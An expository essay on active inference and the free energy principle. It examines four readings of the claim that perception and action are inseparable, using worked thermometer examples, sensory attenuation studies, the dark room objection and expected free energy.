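# Active inference and the claim that perception and action cannot be separated

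## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Active inference is a theory of how organisms perceive, learn and act. It describes all three as ways of reducing the mismatch between what an organism's internal model predicts and what its senses register. The organism can revise its beliefs to fit the world, which is perception, or change the world to fit its beliefs, which is action. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the theory with his collaborators from the mid-2000s onwards, at first as an account of the brain. It is now part of a much broader thesis, the free energy principle. *As One and Many* (2025) formulates this principle as the claim that one can describe any system with a stable boundary as minimising variational free energy, which roughly measures how badly the system's model and beliefs account for its sensory states.

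Proponents often conclude from this that perception and action cannot be separated. Thomas Parr, in *Your brain does not perceive reality, it predicts it*, writes that "perception and action are part of the same process". His first example is reading, where each eye movement selects the data that will best settle what comes next on the page. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), an editorial for a journal issue honouring Friston, states the idea more technically. It says that free energy falls both when an organism changes its beliefs to fit its sensory data and when it acts to change the data to fit its model. Outside neuroscience, *Prediction, pain, and the power of context* (2026), an article about the chiropractic profession, presents active inference as the view that perception and action are "inseparable".

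### Four readings of "cannot be separated"

These statements do not all assert the same thing, and evidence for one reading of the claim often turns up in support of another.

The *one-objective reading* is that perception and action minimise the same quantity. Friston's review, *The free-energy principle* (2010), makes a case of this kind. It surveys several theories of the brain and finds a single optimised quantity in each, which some call value and others surprise. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (2020) likewise puts perception, action and learning under "a single imperative". To establish the reading, a theorist has to write down the function and show that both processes lower it. That leaves open how a brain or a machine lowers it. For example, an engineer could write an estimator and a controller as two programs that run on separate computers and lower the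 same function.

Even this modest reading needs some care, because sources differ on whether the same quantity governs perception and action. Free energy depends on observations, so, as Parr and colleagues note, it cannot be used to rank futures that nobody has observed yet. Later models therefore score courses of action by *expected* free energy, which combines preferred outcomes with expected information. *Reframing the lived experience of persistent dizziness* (2026) assigns variational free energy to perception and expected free energy to action. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* (2026) holds that one imperative governs both, but identifies it with expected free energy in one passage and variational free energy in another. The meaning of "active inference" also varies. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (2025) reserves the term for the choice of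 policies by expected free energy, and treats the control of movement through predicted sensations as a closely related idea.

The *one-mechanism reading* is a claim about construction, that the same machinery carries out perception and action and that nobody could build them as separate modules. The relevant evidence comes from anatomy or engineering. Parr and colleagues mention one proposal that is close to this reading. It treats motor commands as predictions about the body's position and movement, so the motor system would send the same kind of signal as the sensory systems. If the proposal is right about the brain, it shows that one biological design uses shared machinery for perception and action, but it would take a further argument to show that every working design must do so.

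The *data reading* holds that a system can learn an adequate model only from observations it obtains by acting. Parr's examples seem to point toward this reading. He describes Troxler fading, in which the colours around a central cross fade while a viewer stares at it and return once the eyes move. This is good evidence that human vision depends on changing input. It is weaker evidence about learning, since the viewer already has a working model of the visual world, and moving the picture would change the input too. The claim also depends on what "adequate" means. A model that predicts the next reading of a thermometer may be useless for predicting what happens after someone lights a stove.

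Finally, the *agency reading* holds that anything that models the world adequately is thereby an agent, meaning a system that selects its outputs for their predicted effects on the world. This is by far the hardest of the four readings to support by studying animals, because animals are already agents. Even a very tight link between an animal's perception and action cannot show that a model with no means of acting would also be an agent.

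### Surprisal and free energy

All four readings use the same mathematics, which starts with a *generative model*, a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce observations. Its prior, P(s), gives the probability of each hidden state s before any observation. Its likelihood, P(o | s), gives the probability of an observation o if the world is in state s. Their product is the joint probability P(o, s).

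The *surprisal* of an observation is its negative log probability under the model, −ln P(o). It is zero for an observation with probability one and grows as the probability falls. An observation with probability one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with probability one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 6.9. Surprisal depends only on this probability, not on any feeling of surprise. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017), a mathematical review of the theory, gives the example of a fish, for which being out of water is highly atypical regardless of what the fish feels.

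A system usually cannot calculate surprisal directly. To get P(o) it would have to add up P(o, s) over every possible hidden state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of things that vary. Bayes' rule runs into the same sum, because the exact posterior, P(s | o), is the joint probability divided by P(o). Variational inference avoids the sum. The system holds a belief Q(s), a probability distribution of some convenient shape, and adjusts it to lower the *variational free energy*:

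F = E_Q[ ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s) ]

E_Q stands for the average over hidden states, with each state counted according to its probability under Q. Both terms are within reach, since the system has its belief and its model. Now P(o, s) equals P(s | o) times P(o), and substituting this gives

F = E_Q[ ln Q(s) − ln P(s | o) ] − ln P(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the belief from the true posterior, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Free energy is the sum of this divergence and the surprisal, so it can never be smaller than the surprisal. Friston (2010), in *The free-energy principle*, also defines it as an upper bound on surprise. The name comes from an analogy with free energy in thermodynamics, which is a different quantity.

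The belief Q appears in the divergence but not in the surprisal. Updating Q therefore lowers free energy towards the surprisal without changing the surprisal itself. Buckley and colleagues make this point and then take the usual next step, which is to say that the organism reduces surprisal by acting on its environment to change its sensory input. This step gives active inference much of its intuitive force. A numerical example makes it easier to see whether anything requires the step.

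### A thermometer and no heater

Suppose a system expects a room to be at 20 degrees, and its thermometer reads 16. The thermometer is noisy and the expectation is uncertain, so the system has to settle on a best estimate, m. If both kinds of uncertainty follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then free energy reduces, apart from constants, to a sum of squared *prediction errors*, the differences between what the model predicted and what turned up:

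F = ½ [ p_o (o − m)² + p_p (m − 20)² ]

Here o is the reading, and p_o and p_p are the *precisions* of the reading and the prior. Precision is the inverse of variance, so an error in a reliable signal counts for more than the same error in a noisy one.

Let both precisions be 1. If the system keeps its expectation of 20, the reading is off by 4 and F is 8. If it believes the reading of 16 instead, the error falls entirely on the prior and F is again 8. The best belief is 18, where each error is 2 and F is 4. The system can find this value without searching. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) shows for a similar case that the estimate need only follow two pulls, one towards the prior and one towards the evidence, each in proportion to its precision. If the estimate starts at 20, the reading pulls it down until the two pulls balance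 at 18.

The best belief depends on the precisions. With a better thermometer, of precision 4, it is 16.8 and F is 6.4. With a poor one, of precision 0.25, it is 19.2, close to the prior, and F is 1.6. F is lower with the poor thermometer because a reading of 16 is less surprising under a model that allows for large errors. The formula applies only while the precisions stay fixed. A system free to choose them could set both to zero and make F zero whatever the errors, so the full expression contains logarithmic terms that penalise this.

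We can check the derivation by putting the constants back in. With both precisions at 1, the model predicts readings centred on 20 with a variance of 2, and the surprisal of a reading of 16 is about 5.27. If the belief has the right spread, complete free energy is about 9.27 at a belief of 20 and about 5.27 at 18. It drops by 4 because the divergence falls from 4 to zero. Changing the belief about the present temperature does not change the surprisal.

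Action can lower free energy further, since a heater could bring the reading closer to 20. But the system can also lower it by learning. In Bogacz's scheme, the mean of the prior shifts after each observation towards the current estimate. If the thermometer goes on reading 16, the expectation drifts from 20 towards 18, the estimate follows it down, and both end up at 16, with no prediction error left and no action taken. The argument from free energy to action therefore needs an extra premise, that some expectations stay fixed. Buckley and colleagues supply it by treating certain expectations, such as a desired temperature, as constraints that perception cannot satisfy. They note the implicit assumption that these expectations help the organism survive, perhaps because evolution put them there. That is plausible for an animal's body temperature, but the premise comes from biology, and the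 inequality between free energy and surprisal holds without it.

### Minimising free energy on given data

The theory began as an account of perception without action. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, proposed that perception is an unconscious inference in which the perceiver uses an internal model to anticipate and match sensory input. He also introduced a free energy in thermodynamics, but he never connected the two ideas, according to *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel connected them in the 1990s with a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), active inference arrived when theorists added actions to an existing inference scheme.

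The best-known model of this kind is the *predictive coding* network that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built in 1999 to explain some odd responses in the visual cortex. Each level of the network predicts the activity of the level below. Feedback connections carry the predictions down, and feedforward connections carry the prediction errors back up. The network lowers a function with the same form as the thermometer's, with squared errors at each level divided by their variances, plus terms for the priors. Rao and Ballard trained the network on several thousand patches from five photographs. Afterwards, 28 of the 32 error-carrying units they examined responded to a short bar and much less to a long one, as many cortical cells do. In photographs a short edge is usually part of a longer one, so the upper level predicts the long bar well and leaves little error. When Rao and Ballard cut the feedback,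 23 of the 28 units no longer showed this weaker response to long bars.

This is *passive inference*, meaning inference from data that the system neither selects nor influences. The network did not choose its patches and could not alter the photographs. According to Bogacz, Friston's early free-energy model of perception extended this network so that it also represented how uncertain each feature was. Bogacz's tutorial illustrates the model with an animal that stays still and estimates the size of a piece of food from the light the food reflects. The animal expects a size of 3, its receptor registers an intensity of 2 (intensity varies with the square of size), and the estimate settles at about 1.6.

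Dynamic causal modelling, a method for analysing brain scans, is another case from Friston's own field. It fits rival models of how brain regions influence one another and compares them by their free energy. The recordings are complete before the analysis begins. Parr and colleagues list this method and the theory of the brain among Friston's main contributions, and remark that a technique for analysing data became a hypothesis about how brains perceive. The shared mathematics does unify the two, but it also means that minimising free energy cannot by itself make something an agent, unless the analysis software also counts as one.

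The same holds in machine learning. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each image into a probability distribution over a few hidden variables and then reconstructs the image from them. Its training loss is free energy with the terms regrouped:

F = −E_Q[ ln P(o | s) ] + D[ Q(s) ‖ P(s) ]

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term penalises poor reconstructions, much as the thermometer's error did, and the second penalises beliefs that stray far from the prior. In *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis on self-driving cars, Hu (2022) derives this loss for a learner he calls "a passive observer of the world". He gives video prediction as the example and adds actions only afterwards.

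Hu's addition bears on the data reading. He puts an expert driver's actions into the generative model alongside the camera images and calls the result active inference. Training lowers free energy on recordings of both. The learner receives no reward and does not interact with an environment during training, yet it learns a model of the road and a driving policy, which Hu then tested in a simulator. Somebody had to drive to produce the recordings, so the case does not show that a system could learn as much from data in which nobody acts. But it is evidence against the stricter idea that the learner itself must act.

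## How action joined prediction error, 2006 to 2013

The systems described so far can revise their beliefs but cannot change their data. In 2006, Friston, James Kilner and Lee Harrison let a system also lower its free energy by changing how it samples its environment. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel tested the idea in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) on the mountain-car problem, a standard test for learning algorithms. An underpowered car sits in a valley and can climb out only if it first backs up the opposite slope to gain speed. The simulated agents arrived at the same kind of behaviour that reinforcement learning produces by training a system on rewards, although they had no reward signal.

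By 2010 Friston's group had simulated eye movements and goal-directed movements in the same way. They concluded that to make a movement, an organism need only expect its sensory consequences. Much of the later argument is about whether a state that produces movement still counts as an expectation.

### One function, two equations

The formal change was small. Let m be the system's estimate of a hidden state, o its observation, and a the setting of whatever it can move, such as a muscle or a valve. The estimate and the action both change in whichever direction lowers free energy:

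dm/dt = −∂F/∂m

da/dt = −∂F/∂a

Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, use a fuller version of these equations to simulate a person pressing on their own hand. Their perception equation has an extra term that moves the estimate along its expected path, because an estimate of a moving object must keep changing even when there is no error to correct.

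Action does not appear in the formula for F. It makes a difference only through the observations it changes, so for the normal distributions of the thermometer example the second equation becomes

da/dt = (∂o/∂a) × p_o (m − o)

The factor ∂o/∂a measures how much the observation changes when the action changes slightly. The rest of the rule is the gap between estimate and observation, weighted by precision. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, point out that this rule depends explicitly on the observation, whereas a standard controller uses an estimate of the hidden state.

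The regrouped formula for the variational autoencoder writes free energy, F, as *complexity* minus *accuracy*. Complexity, the divergence term, does not contain the observation. Accuracy, E_Q[ ln P(o | s) ], is high when the belief makes the observation probable. For any given belief, action can therefore lower F only by changing the observation in a way that raises accuracy. Complexity may still fall afterwards, once the belief responds to the new observation.

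The one-objective reading holds here by construction, since both equations contain the same F. The equations are also coupled, because action depends on the estimate and the estimate depends on the observations that action produces. But this coupling does not make them inseparable. They could still run as separate programs that exchange m and o.

The exact form of the action rule varied in these years. *What is value* (2012) gives a version for systems that act in discrete steps. In this version, internal states minimise the free energy of the observations received so far, while action selects the next observation that will have the lowest free energy on average. Preferences about outcomes further ahead came with expected free energy.

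### The thermometer gets a heater

In the earlier example, the thermometer read 16, the prior expectation was 20, and both precisions were 1. The best estimate was 18 and F was 4, with the errors in the reading and the prior contributing 2 each. The system now gains a heater that raises the reading by one degree for each unit of action.

The example is easiest to follow if perception and action take turns. The heater first raises the reading to 18, which removes the reading's error and cuts F to 2. The estimate then moves to 19, midway between the reading and the prior, and F falls to 1. More heating brings the reading to 19, and the estimate then moves to 19.5. The reading and the estimate both approach 20, and F approaches 0. In the equations the two processes run together, but the end point is the same.

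The passive learner in the earlier example also ended with no prediction error, but it did so at 16 degrees, by learning to expect a cold room. The final value of F therefore does not show whether the system changed the room or its expectation.

How hard the system pushes depends on the prior. With a sensor precision of 1 and one degree per unit of action, the push is simply m − o, the gap between belief and evidence. Before any heating, with the thermometer at 16, the prior's precision sets this gap:

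| Precision of the prior | Belief | Push to act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 16.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 16 | 0 |

In the last row, the system's belief always matches its thermometer reading, so nothing drives it to turn the heater on, even though it has a belief, a model of its sensor and a working heater. In the other rows, a gap between the belief and the reading remains until the reading reaches 20, so the room eventually warms to that temperature, though more slowly when the prior is weaker.

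Sensor noise also creates gaps between the reading and the estimate. If the reading briefly jumps to 17 and the estimate lags, the rule turns the heater down, and if the reading dips to 15, the rule turns it up. These errors have no steady direction, so on average they neither warm nor cool the room. To keep pushing the temperature one way, the system needs an expectation that continues to differ from the evidence.

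This is an odd way to use an estimate. A statistician who knew that such rooms average 20 degrees, and whose noisy thermometer read 16, would also estimate 18. But she would attribute the two-degree gap between her estimate and the reading to noise in the thermometer, which is no reason to heat the room. The action rule responds to the same gap by heating the room. Holding a match under the thermometer would close the gap equally well, because the rule responds to the reading and not to the room's temperature.

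The example counts against the agency reading, at least for models of this kind. The more closely a system's belief follows the evidence, the less the system is driven to act. If the belief follows the evidence completely, the system only observes.

### Predictions in place of motor commands

According to active inference, the brain produces movement by predicting what the body will feel, whereas in conventional accounts it sends commands to the muscles. These predictions concern *proprioception*, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body.

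To bend an arm, the brain predicts the signals that the muscles would send if the arm were bending. Because the arm is not yet bending, receptors in the muscles send different signals. The spinal cord compares the predicted signals with the actual ones, and the difference excites the motor neurons that contract the muscle. As the muscle contracts, the actual signals move closer to the predicted ones and the excitation fades. This is a classical reflex arc with a prediction as its input. In Brown and colleagues' description, motor neurons act as prediction error units, and the brain's model need not include the reflexes.

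The wiring of the reflex supplies the factor ∂o/∂a. Contracting a muscle changes the signal from its receptors in a consistent direction, so the spinal cord can reduce the error without a model of the arm. Similarly, an electrician can wire the heater so that a thermometer reading below the estimate turns it up. Since the scheme has no motor command in the usual sense, it also doesn't need an *efference copy*, the duplicate of the command that other theories use to predict the command's sensory effects.

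The idea that an anticipated sensation can produce a movement is much older than the free energy principle. William James wrote in 1890 that the idea of a movement's sensory effects immediately precedes the movement and helps to produce it. Modern *ideomotor* theories add that the same neural structures represent an event whether a person perceives it or brings it about. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, argues that if thinking of a movement activates the pattern that produces it, these theories do not explain how anyone can imagine raising an arm without raising it. They also do not explain why the sight and feel of a motionless arm do not cancel the intention to move it. Active inference answers both questions by appealing to the precision of proprioceptive errors in the spinal cord. Reflexes produce the movement when this precision is high, but not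 when it is low, as when a person merely watches or imagines a movement.

This account gives the one-mechanism reading its best support so far, because the same estimate explains sensations and causes movements. However, Brown and colleagues also describe active inference as a predictive coding scheme equipped "with classical reflex arcs". Without those arcs, the scheme would still be a working perceptual system, much like Rao and Ballard's network, and could draw inferences from whatever data arrived. In this design, then, the dependence is mainly that of action on the perceptual machinery.

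### Turning down the senses

The second of Wiese's questions leads to the most testable part of the theory. Suppose someone intends to pick up a pencil. Her brain predicts the feeling of an extending arm while every receptor signals that the arm is still. According to *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, either the body can move or the prediction can change. If the errors ascending to the brain carry too much weight, they correct the prediction before the reflexes can fulfill it, and the arm stays still.

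The proposed solution is *sensory attenuation*, in which the brain temporarily lowers the precision of its sensory evidence so that the prediction lasts long enough for action to fulfil it. The thermometer example shows why the reduction has to be selective. If the sensor's precision falls from 1 to 0.25, the estimate rises from 18 to 19.2 and the gap widens from 2 to 3.2. But the action rule multiplies the gap by the same precision, so the push falls from 2 to 0.8. Attenuation helps only if it reduces the weight of the error that corrects the belief without reducing the weight of the error that drives the reflex. If the reflex's weight stayed at 1, the push would rise to 3.2.

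Brown and colleagues built a minimal simulation of the conflict. A simulated subject can press on its own hand, and so can something else. The subject can tell the two forces apart because touch registers both and proprioception registers only its own. The more force the subject believes it is producing, the less precision its model assigns to its senses, and a parameter γ controls how much the precision falls.

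Brown and colleagues then gave the subject a prior belief that its own force was about to rise briefly. With γ at 6, the belief persisted and the subject's reflexes fulfilled it by pressing. With γ at 2, precise sensory errors overrode the belief, so the subject inferred with high confidence that nothing was changing and barely moved. Movement faded as γ fell from 6 to −4 and attenuation weakened. The value of 2 deserves little weight, because the researchers describe movement there as "profoundly suppressed" in one passage and as about half its maximum in another. They compare the failure to "choking" in sport, when skilled athletes attend too closely to a movement and can no longer produce it.

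#### What people feel when they press on themselves

The same simulation may explain the *force-matching illusion*. In experiments by Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues, participants felt a force and then tried to reproduce it. When they used a joystick to control a robot, they matched the force fairly well. When they pressed on themselves directly, they pressed too hard, which suggests that forces people produce themselves feel weaker than external ones.

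In the simulation, attenuation leaves the estimate of a self-made force about right but makes it less certain. Brown and colleagues assume that people report the lower edge of their 90% confidence interval. This edge drops as the interval widens, so the simulated subject reports less force than it is producing. The results resemble the human data at forces from half to twice the normal level, but this depends on the reporting assumption. A subject who reported the middle of the interval would show little or no illusion. Brown and colleagues call the assumption important and acknowledge that little research has directly tested how sensory uncertainty affects perceived intensity.

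People with schizophrenia show a weaker illusion, so their matches are more accurate. Brown and colleagues modeled this by reducing attenuation and raising the log precision at higher levels by four units, which multiplies precision by about 55. The simulated subject could move again and judged forces correctly. But it also inferred an outside force that did not exist, as if something pushed its hand against its finger whenever the finger pressed on the hand. The reflexes operate only while the sensed force is less than the predicted force. When the senses and the intention are both very precise, the model can explain this difference only by an opposing force. Brown and colleagues connect the result with delusions of outside control. They also suggest a link to paranoia but concede that this overstretches the argument.

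The main rival explanation is that self-made touch feels weak because the brain predicts it well. Some evidence favours active inference. During movement, people are also less sensitive to touches applied by an experimenter, which a motor command could not predict, and this effect can begin up to 400 milliseconds before the movement. Research on self-tickling is harder to interpret. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues (1999) found that people could tickle themselves better when a robot disturbed their movements, as the rival theory predicts. George Van Doorn and colleagues (2015) found no such increase when participants were unaware of the disturbances. When participants were told to watch for disturbances, touches they did not make themselves no longer felt more ticklish than self-made ones.

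Wiese attributes these results to attention, which active inference equates with raising the precision of a signal. On this account, watching for the disturbances drew attention away from the skin in Van Doorn's experiment, whereas the disturbances in Blakemore's experiment drew attention towards it. This is possible, but because the explanation can appeal to attention shifting in either direction, it needs an independent measure of where attention went.

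Later work has kept the central claim. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, for instance, treats a temporary reduction in the weight of bodily sensation as necessary for starting to move. The behavioural evidence suggests that moving changes how strongly people feel things. It is weaker evidence that people could not move without this reduction, because that conclusion comes from simulations that researchers designed so that intention and sensation compete.

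### Does action require a false belief?

If the account is correct, the brain has to underestimate the reliability of its own senses in order to move. Wiese defends this conclusion and argues that the underestimate is useful *because* it is wrong. He contrasts it with a convex car mirror, which makes other cars look too far away as a tolerable side effect of providing a wider view. He argues that the underestimate itself reliably makes action possible, so it is neither a lucky mistake nor a by-product.

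The precision setting can be false only if it represents something, and a switch that merely shuts out the senses would not. Wiese argues that the setting is not such a switch, because people in the force-matching task can still feel, though less strongly, how hard they are pressing. This does not rule out a volume control, which has intermediate settings but does not represent how reliable the sound is. The simulation by Brown and colleagues gives a better answer to the objection. The setting that lets the simulated subject move also widens its confidence intervals, so the subject becomes less sure of what it feels. That makes the setting look more like an estimate of reliability than a volume control.

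The word "requires" is also too strong. The subject that models schizophrenia moves without normal attenuation because its intention has such high precision. Wiese accepts that the system can shift the balance in two ways, by trusting the senses too little or the intention too much, so underestimating the senses is not strictly necessary. The theory needs some imbalance that keeps present evidence from correcting the prediction, though in both cases the system misjudges how much confidence to place in the senses or the intention.

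The prediction itself looks more obviously false, because the brain represents the arm as moving before it moves. In the heater example, the system with a strong prior estimates that the room is at 19.2 degrees when all its evidence points to 16. Baltieri and Buckley use a similar fiction to control a simulated block that slides without friction. The controller's model includes an imaginary spring that pulls the block to a chosen position, and the controller acts to make the block move as though the spring were there. They write that priors can bias the estimator to infer "desired rather than observed states".

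Wiese leaves this second candidate open. A prediction that action will make true may be more like a desire than a belief, and a desire, such as wanting hot tea, is not a mistake just because it is unfulfilled.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. Beliefs should change to fit the world, while the world should change to fit desires. In *Perception versus action*, Shea (2013) uses this distinction against the idea that prediction error makes perception and action the same kind of process. He allows that the computations may be the same but argues that the states involved have different directions of fit. On his account, perceptual states have indicative content, meaning that they represent how things are, and the system adjusts them to fit the world. The corresponding states in action have imperative content and serve as a fixed target,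 which the agent changes the world to match.

The heater example seems to support this. The system's estimate changes with the evidence, but its expectation of 20 stays fixed while the room's temperature changes to match it. Calling both "predictions" describes their place in the formula but not how they differ in what they do.

An earlier paper by Friston and colleagues, published in 2011 and quoted by Wiese, provides a reply. They write that active inference creates a circular causality that "destroys conventional distinctions" between sensory and motor representations. In their account, the same neurons encode expectations about the causes of sensation and help to bring those causes about through action. Wiese takes this to suggest that such states may have no single direction of fit, although he does not settle the matter.

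The reply is most convincing for the estimate, not the fixed expectation. As the room warms, the estimate rises from 18 towards 20. It follows the thermometer reading, as a belief should, but it also stays ahead of the reading and drives the heater, as a target would. Calling it only a belief or only a goal would leave out one of these roles. So the reply succeeds against the view that any system that acts must store its beliefs and its goals in separate places.

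It does not eliminate Shea's distinction, though. Suppose the heater breaks and the thermometer stays at 16. The system should lower the 20 if it is a forecast, as the passive learner did, but keep it if it is a target, and perhaps call a repairer. The formula for F is the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from the extra premise that keeps some expectations fixed, for instance through a rule that excludes them from learning.

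Shea's distinction also shows how a system can act without false beliefs. An ordinary thermostat stores its set point separately, so it can register 16 degrees correctly, compare that with 20 and turn on the heat without representing the room as warmer than it is. If brains work as active inference proposes, Wiese may be right that they act by misrepresenting something. But the thermostat shows that the misrepresentation results from storing goals as predictions and is not required for action in general.

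## The dark room objection and expected free energy, 2012 to 2026

The *dark room problem* is an objection to the claim that organisms act to reduce prediction error. If they did, they would presumably look for places where their sensations are easy to predict, and a dark, silent room would be ideal. Nothing in it changes, so an animal could soon predict everything it would sense there and would have no reason to leave. Yet most animals avoid such places.

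*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room objection as several worries: whether the theory has any empirical content when stated very generally, whether it can specify which environment an animal will seek if not the dark room, and whether it can account for exploration. Friston and his colleagues first replied that animals expect not to be in dark rooms. A later reply appeals to expected free energy, which gives action a different quantity to minimise from perception and so makes it harder to claim that the two share a single objective.

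### Surprise relative to a model

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), by Friston, Thornton and Clark, is a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton presents a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, the best strategy is to block the senses or find the nearest dark room. If it depends instead on how the agent interprets its sensations, the theory has to explain where suitable interpretations come from. A spectator who expects football but sees the players running round the edge of the pitch can reduce her surprise by deciding that this is an athletics meeting. Thornton objects that reducing surprise cannot explain how she arrived at that interpretation, because surprise is only defined once she has one.

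Friston accepts that surprise depends on the agent's model and argues that this dependence solves the problem. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of one in a thousand and divides the rest equally among eight ordinary scenes. In the dark room the animal's sensations never vary, but their average surprisal is 6.9 because darkness is improbable. Outdoors, where the eight scenes turn up equally often, its sensations vary much more, yet their average surprisal is about 2.1. The animal therefore lowers its surprisal by leaving. Friston adds that some species live in caves, and that their evolved models make darkness unsurprising.

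This answers the simplest form of the objection, as long as the model stays fixed. An animal that could learn to expect darkness would have no reason to leave the dark room, just as the passive learner came to expect the cold.

Thornton mainly objects that the theory does not specify the agent's model. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, each of which sees a pink blob and tries to reduce its own surprise. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another finds nothing surprising and does nothing. A third, whose model favours checked textures, wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag. The fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees. All four follow the same principle, so the principle alone cannot predict what any of them will do.

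Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Clark doubts that this settles the matter, because many species share a woodland and none is obviously its optimal inhabitant. Friston also accepts that part of the account is tautological, as "the fittest survive" can be. He locates its explanatory content in how organisms keep surprise low, which he says requires them to perceive.

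The reply also leaves exploration unexplained. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* describes the dark room objection as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise", but treats why agents actively seek out new states as a separate question. An animal that expects daylight has a reason to leave the room, but that expectation does not explain why it would explore once outside.

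### The objection returns in 2020

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection against predictive processing, the family of theories on which the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. They argue that hunger would not drive such a mind out of the room, because someone who lies still can easily predict growing hungrier. They grant that a prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" would drive it out, but they object that predictions of this kind explain too much. On this account, people would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

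Sun and Firestone compare explanations based on self-prediction with behaviourism, the theory that rewards and punishments explain behaviour. B. F. Skinner said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything, and Sun and Firestone raise the same objection to self-prediction.

Two groups replied in the same journal. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, say that organisms make optimistic predictions, such as that their glucose will stay adequate during a famine, and then act to fulfil them. Precision determines which predictions prevail. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than the bodily expectation of being fed. They also say the account becomes testable once someone specifies an organism's body, niche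 and initial expectations, because everything else should then follow from minimising long-term error.

That is a fair standard, but it requires researchers to measure the initial expectations independently. If they infer from the striker's not eating that her ideology had high precision, Sun and Firestone's complaint still applies.

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a nutrient drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it meets every bodily expectation, and suggest that people would still leave. They then argue that "optimistic" means predicting what one wants, so the appeal to optimistic predictions relies on the desires that predictive processing was supposed to replace. Finally, they consider pessimistic predictions. Someone who predicts that he will drink too much tonight may bring less cash to prevent it, but if predictions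 worked like goals, this one should make him drink more.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent which minimises error over a long period has to learn about its world, even if learning raises error at first. They conclude that it should minimise *expected* free energy, which rewards it for gaining information. Sun and Firestone answer that nobody has specified how long the period is. They also point out that people replay favourite songs, and that a terminally ill patient may take the trip she always wanted, though neither seems likely to improve later predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their account may not explain poetry reading in detail. They describe the free energy principle as a framework for generating testable models, not a testable hypothesis itself.

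### Two forms of expected free energy

Expected free energy scores a *policy*, a possible course of action, written π. It uses two probability models. The first, Q, gives the hidden states s and observations o that the agent predicts if it follows the policy. The second, written C here, gives high probability to the states and observations it prefers. The score is

G(π) = E_Q[ ln Q(s | π) − ln C(s, o) ]

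where the average covers both the hidden states and the observations that Q predicts. A lower score is better. The formula looks very like variational free energy, with preferences in place of the model of the world and predicted observations in place of an actual one.

Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, break the score down in two ways. For the first, assume that the preference model shares the likelihood P(o | s) with the model of the world, so that the two differ only over states. Then C(s, o) equals P(o | s) times C(s), and

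G(π) = D[ Q(s | π) ‖ C(s) ] + E_Q[ H(o | s) ]

The first term is *risk*, the divergence of predicted states from preferred ones. The second is *ambiguity*, in which H(o | s) is the entropy of the observation given the state, a measure of how noisy the observation is.

For the second form, split C(s, o) into C(o) times C(s | o) instead. Then replace C(s | o), the belief about the state that the preference model would support after an observation, with Q(s | o, π), the belief that the agent expects to hold. This gives

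G*(π) = −E_Q[ ln C(o) ] − E_Q[ D[ Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ] ]

The first term is low when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. The second subtracts the *information gain*, which is how much the agent expects the observation to change its belief. The replacement drops a divergence that is never negative, so G* is a lower bound on G and equals it only when the two beliefs match. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, note that modellers may specify preferences over either states or outcomes. Modellers who choose outcomes can use G* directly as the score.

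### Two cues and a dark corner

Suppose something is equally likely to be hidden on the left or the right, and the agent can consult one of two cues before it looks. The reliable cue points to the correct side 90% of the time, and the other does so 50% of the time. The agent has no preference between left and right. Logarithms are base 2, so the scores are in bits.

Both cues have zero risk, since the predicted and preferred states are both split evenly. The ambiguity is 0.47 bits for the reliable cue and 1 bit for the uninformative one, so the reliable cue is better by 0.53 bits. The second form gives the same scores. Its outcome term is 1 bit for each cue, because the agent prefers the two readings equally, and subtracting the reliable cue's information gain of 0.53 bits leaves 0.47.

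Now suppose the agent would rather not use the reliable cue, perhaps because it is unpleasant to reach. If its preferences make using the other cue about 1.5 times as probable, the reliable cue's score rises by 0.6 bits. The scores become 1.07 for the reliable cue and 1 for the coin toss, so the agent chooses the coin toss. Expected free energy therefore measures information and comfort on one scale, which lets an agent weigh one against the other. It also counts the 0.53 bits in the reliable cue's favor even if the agent never uses the answer.

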